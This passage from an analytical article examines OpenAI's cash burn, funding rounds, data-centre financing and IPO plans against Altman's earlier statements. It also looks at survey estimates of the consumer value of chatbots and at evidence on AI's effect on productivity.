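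### When OpenAI passed each of Altman's sums

The dates depend a good deal on the measure, and the gap in 2023 leaves some of them uncertain.

| Measure | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash burn | 2024 at the latest | 2025 | not yet |
| Operating loss | probably 2022 | 2024 at the latest | possibly 2026 |
| Net loss | 2022 | 2024 at the latest | 2025, but only with other owners' share included |
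| Total costs | 2022 | 2024 at the latest | third quarter of 2026 |

OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to The Information, so it passed $5 billion for the year some time in the second half. It was burning much less at the time of Altman's talk. In the first half of 2024 it burned $340 million, an annual rate of $680 million, which is somewhat more than the $520 million Belani had asked about.

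Total costs passed $50 billion around the start of September 2026, if OpenAI spent at an even pace through the third quarter. Without share-based pay and the other items that the adjusted loss leaves out, costs were about $50 billion by the end of that month. The operating loss will pass $50 billion for the year if the fourth-quarter loss is at least $14.9 billion, which is $1.4 billion more than the third quarter's.

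OpenAI should burn just under $50 billion in both 2026 and 2027 if its forecasts hold. But Altman said "a year", which could mean any twelve months. If OpenAI burns a quarter of next year's $40 billion by the end of March, its burn over the previous twelve months will be about $51 billion. The total might well be lower, because in 2024 and 2025 OpenAI burned much less in the first half of the year than in the second.

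Together, the forecasts imply that OpenAI would burn more than $50 billion, Altman's highest figure, in at least one year from 2028 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion forecast for 2026 and 2027 from the July projection of $278 billion leaves $193 billion for those three years, an average of about $64 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts made five months apart.

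## Whether OpenAI can pay its bills and create more value than it spends

If its forecasts are right, OpenAI will spend about $80 billion in cash in 2026, and customers will cover about $35 billion of that. That is less than half, down from roughly three-fifths in 2025. Investors have made up the difference so far, so OpenAI has met Altman's condition about paying the bills if their money counts. On these forecasts, it would move further from meeting that condition with customers' money alone.

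### The funding rounds

OpenAI has completed three funding rounds since the talk and is trying to close a fourth. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (2025) gives the terms of the first. OpenAI announced the second in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) and gave the terms of the third on the day it closed (OpenAI, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) covers the first part of the fourth.

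| Round | Amount | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 (still open) | $20 billion sought, about $11 billion raised | $1.25 trillion | Dina; The Straits Times |

Staff also sold shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, but that money went to them and not to OpenAI.

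Three companies promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing services and chips, so some of their money will come back to them as sales.

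The current round has been harder. OpenAI initially sought $30 billion or more, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. A social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the total at $15 billion in mid-November. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* still reported about $11 billion on 2 December, and OpenAI has given investors more time.

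Since the talk, OpenAI has raised or been promised about $180 billion, or about $145 billion without the conditional part of Amazon's money. OpenAI will have burned about $55 billion from 2024 through 2026, so it could start 2027 with around $90 billion if the other investors have all paid in full. That is more than twice what it expects to burn in 2027.

OpenAI's forecasts imply that it will burn about $193 billion from 2028 through 2030, but it would start that period with only about $50 billion. It would need roughly another $145 billion, or $110 billion if Amazon pays the rest of its share.

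### Data centres that other companies pay for first

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Yet the amount of cash OpenAI expected to burn from 2026 through 2030 fell from about $305 billion in its May forecast to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes this mainly to partners, who finance much of the building.

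OpenAI's data centre partners include Oracle and SoftBank, and it also rents computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. If OpenAI built a $10 billion data centre itself, the whole amount would count as burn during construction. If a partner borrowed the money, built the centre and rented it to OpenAI for $3 billion a year, OpenAI would pay nothing until the centre opened. By then, customers' payments might cover the rent, and some of the rent might fall due after 2030, outside the forecast. OpenAI would pay more in the end, because the partner would have to cover its interest and make a profit.

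Higher expected sales probably matter at least as much. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that documents from the summer of 2025 forecast revenue of about $200 billion in 2030. The July 2026 presentation forecast $350 billion. OpenAI's revenue forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2030 alone total about $490 billion, so it evidently expects customers to pay for a large part of the computing.

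The apparent contradiction also depends on comparing figures with different starting months, February for computing and May for burn. Early in 2026, OpenAI had forecast a five-year burn of only $179 billion. From then until July, that forecast rose by about $100 billion and planned computing rose by about $256 billion. Stan adds that the February target may have covered only computing, in which case part of the increase comes from a change of definition.

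Partners' money lets OpenAI pay its bills later, but it still has to pay them. A company with a long lease still owes the rent if its sales disappoint, and if it can't pay, its partners still owe their lenders. In late 2025 OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity alone, for demand it had not foreseen.

### Borrowing and going public

OpenAI could also borrow more itself. In March it had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion. But it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reported that bankers for both companies wanted investment-grade ratings quickly, because these would give the companies access to the much larger corporate bond market.

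A stock-market listing would raise money without adding debt. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By September he had ruled out 2026. He told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do it (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were moving irresponsibly.

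Altman may well have meant it. But until OpenAI lists or reaches the milestone, Amazon can hold back its $35 billion. Anthropic went public in November and raised more than $100 billion, which shows that public investors can supply about as much as OpenAI would still need through 2030 with Amazon's help. However, two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly.

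### Losses and sales

Critics of OpenAI's finances can point to Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost $1.35 per dollar, and its loss for the quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses to date. The two companies calculate revenue differently, but accounting choices are unlikely to explain so large a gap. An investor in both said of their valuations that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

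OpenAI and Anthropic were burning cash at similar rates relative to revenue as late as 2025. Anthropic then planned to let its costs grow more in line with its sales. It got about 80% of its revenue from businesses and stayed out of image and video generation, which needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI bought far more capacity and started a video app, a web browser and a consumer device. Smith warned that this strategy needed almost constant fundraising and could backfire if markets cooled on AI, and the slow autumn funding round suggests he was right to worry.

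OpenAI's reported sales have also raised doubts. In October it gave its annualised revenue, a recent rate of sales scaled up to a full year, as about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year and rising quickly, which makes the $50 billion figure believable but is hard to reconcile with $70 billion.

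OpenAI's best answer to doubts about its finances is its growth. Third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter and almost three times that of a year earlier. Businesses supplied more than 40% of revenue in March and, according to Brockman, most of it by November. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it (Fortune, 2025).

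OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027. To reach that, its revenue would need to grow by a little over 30% every quarter from the nearly $13 billion it needs this quarter. Revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly 50% in the third. The target is possible, but another quarter like the second would make it hard to reach.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. The audited accounts for that year only partly support her. OpenAI's operating loss was $1.7 billion larger than its research and development budget, so it would have lost money even with no research. She had a better case in cash terms, because OpenAI burned only about $8 billion. But cutting research might not have kept the company at break-even for long, because customers would probably leave if its models stopped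 improving.

According to documents from the summer of 2025, OpenAI would start bringing in more cash than it spends in 2029 or 2030. Its forecasts for both cash burn and revenue have risen a great deal since then. OpenAI probably won't meet Altman's condition in the strict sense before the end of the decade.

### Whether Altman stayed indifferent

Over dinner in August 2025, Altman told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres in the not very distant future. He predicted that economists would worry and call the spending reckless, and that OpenAI would answer "Let us do our thing", according to Insurance Journal. He still had no clear answer to Belani's question about where the money would come from, though he suspected OpenAI could design a new kind of financial instrument to pay for computing. He expected "huge profits" eventually, but also thought investors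 as a whole were overexcited about AI and some would lose money.

Altman was less relaxed that autumn when Brad Gerstner, whose firm owns OpenAI shares, asked him on a podcast how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit $1.4 trillion to computing. He replied, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer", and then said "enough". He said revenue was well above $13 billion, although the audited figure for the year turned out to be $13.07 billion. He also said he would love to see people who predicted OpenAI's collapse bet against its shares and lose. At Stanford, he had answered much the same question by talking about AGI.

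The $600 billion target OpenAI set in February 2026 is not directly comparable with its earlier $1.4 trillion in commitments, because the target ran only to 2030 and the commitments ran over eight years. OpenAI presented the lower figure as moderation, but by July the plan had risen to $856 billion.

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, though Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort". In August OpenAI said advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of what it expects to burn in 2026. Advertising has covered little of OpenAI's costs so far, but Altman's willingness to accept it suggests that he cares about paying the bills, consistent with the condition he set at Stanford.

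Altman had joked at Stanford that someone more business-minded at OpenAI probably worried about the spending. Friar joined after the talk, in June 2024, and came to fit that description. *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera* (Peers) recounts an April 2026 report in The Information that she doubted OpenAI was ready to go public or able to support its server commitments. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* describes her concern that slowing revenue growth might not sustain the $600 billion plan. Altman had reportedly left her out of key financial meetings, and since August 2025 she had reported to another executive, Fidji Simo, according to Fortune (2026).

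All these accounts are based on The Information's report, and they don't show that Friar opposed the spending as a whole. Within months, the outcome on the listing matched what she wanted, although Altman gave safety as the reason. Revenue growth fell to 18% in the second quarter and then recovered strongly.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

A company's revenue can be a small part of the value it creates. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the later twentieth century. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites his result and finds a similar pattern for chatbots.

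The economists surveyed American adults who use AI tools. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one sum, which a computer picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much the average user would need to be paid, then multiplied that by the number of users and by twelve months.

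| Survey | US users | Average value per month | Median value per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 98.8 million | $98 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115.3 million | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users. For 2024, Collis estimated $97 billion, using the same $98 a month as the 2025 survey.

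These estimates add up to about $390 billion for 2024 through 2026, around seven times the $55 billion that OpenAI will have burned. They cover every company's chatbots, but OpenAI would match its burn if it accounted for only about one-seventh of the value. In the March survey, 81% of users used ChatGPT.

But the average depends heavily on a few enthusiastic users. About 12% of people refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them as valuing the tools at exactly $500, so they account for about $60 of the $124.50. If every user had the median value, the total would be only about $16 billion a year, roughly a third of OpenAI's 2026 burn. The median is the wrong figure for a total because it ignores how much heavy users gain, but it shows how little a typical user would miss these tools for a month.

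The estimate could be too low or too high. Some of the 12% might want thousands of dollars, so the $500 cap may make it too low. But nobody had to give up a chatbot, and people often answer differently when real money is at stake.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses records of what American households did online instead of hypothetical questions. Households that started using ChatGPT spent as much time as before on productive activities such as education and job searches, and more time on digital leisure. The paper concludes that ChatGPT made the productive tasks more efficient and freed up time. That is plausible, but the pattern would look the same if people had simply spent longer online.

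### What the comparison leaves out

The hardest question is how much of the surplus to credit to OpenAI. If ChatGPT vanished tomorrow, most users could switch to Gemini or Claude and lose little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different chatbots valued them, which suggests that the tools are close substitutes. If so, OpenAI's own contribution is small. But ChatGPT started the boom, and without it, rivals might have released their chatbots years later. In that case, OpenAI could claim some credit for the value of their products too.

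The costs are also incomplete, because OpenAI's burn doesn't include what its partners have spent on data centres, or what Google and Anthropic spent on the chatbots that provide part of the surplus. A fair comparison for society would weigh the value of all chatbots against the cost of building them, minus what the data centres will still be worth later. The total cost would be far more than $55 billion.

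Other omissions lead the surveys to understate the value OpenAI creates. The surveys cover only the United States, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users worldwide in March. They also leave out the profits that businesses make by using AI, and any faster progress in science.

Harms could offset much of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention digital addiction and the loss of expertise but put no figure on either. If a student demanded $200 to give up a chatbot that is leaving him less able to write, the survey would count that as $200 of benefit. It also leaves out losses to people who don't use AI, such as a translator whose clients have switched to it.

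The benefits to American users alone have probably exceeded the cash OpenAI has burned so far. It is much less certain whether AI as a whole has been worth its cost.

### Growth figures and AGI

Altman suggested at Stanford that very capable AI might leave economic growth unchanged for years. Two years later, the evidence was beginning to suggest otherwise, at least in the United States. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had found no sign of AI in national productivity figures, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. He noted that the economist Jason Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson that AI was raising productivity. In April, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still wrote that official statistics did not fully reflect AI's effects.

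Economists disagree about how large AI's effect on productivity will become. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Brynjolfsson, who expects potentially massive gains, with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that very large gains were hard to foresee from the tasks AI was then meant to do. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI will make American GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. That would be a lot of money, but it would add only about 0.15 percentage points to growth each year, which is easy to miss in figures that statisticians keep revising. If the effect turns out to be this modest, Altman's scenario will be nearly right.

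Altman had also said the spending was worth it because OpenAI was making AGI. OpenAI now talks about AGI less as an event it could announce. It put the term in the title of its 2025 funding announcement, but in the 2026 announcement, for three times as much money, it didn't mention AGI and promised an "AI superapp". Brockman's view of AGI as a "spiritual concept" can't be tested. Current models don't appear to meet the more concrete definition in OpenAI's Charter. None of the six models that Hong tested was good enough to work at Epoch AI.

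The condition about value doesn't depend on AGI, though, and "eventually" gives it no deadline. If the benefits looked too small in 2030, Altman could say they were still coming. Even bankruptcy wouldn't prove that OpenAI had created too little value, because people might keep benefiting from its research after its investors lost their money. Large harms could also appear later and outweigh benefits that seem secure today.
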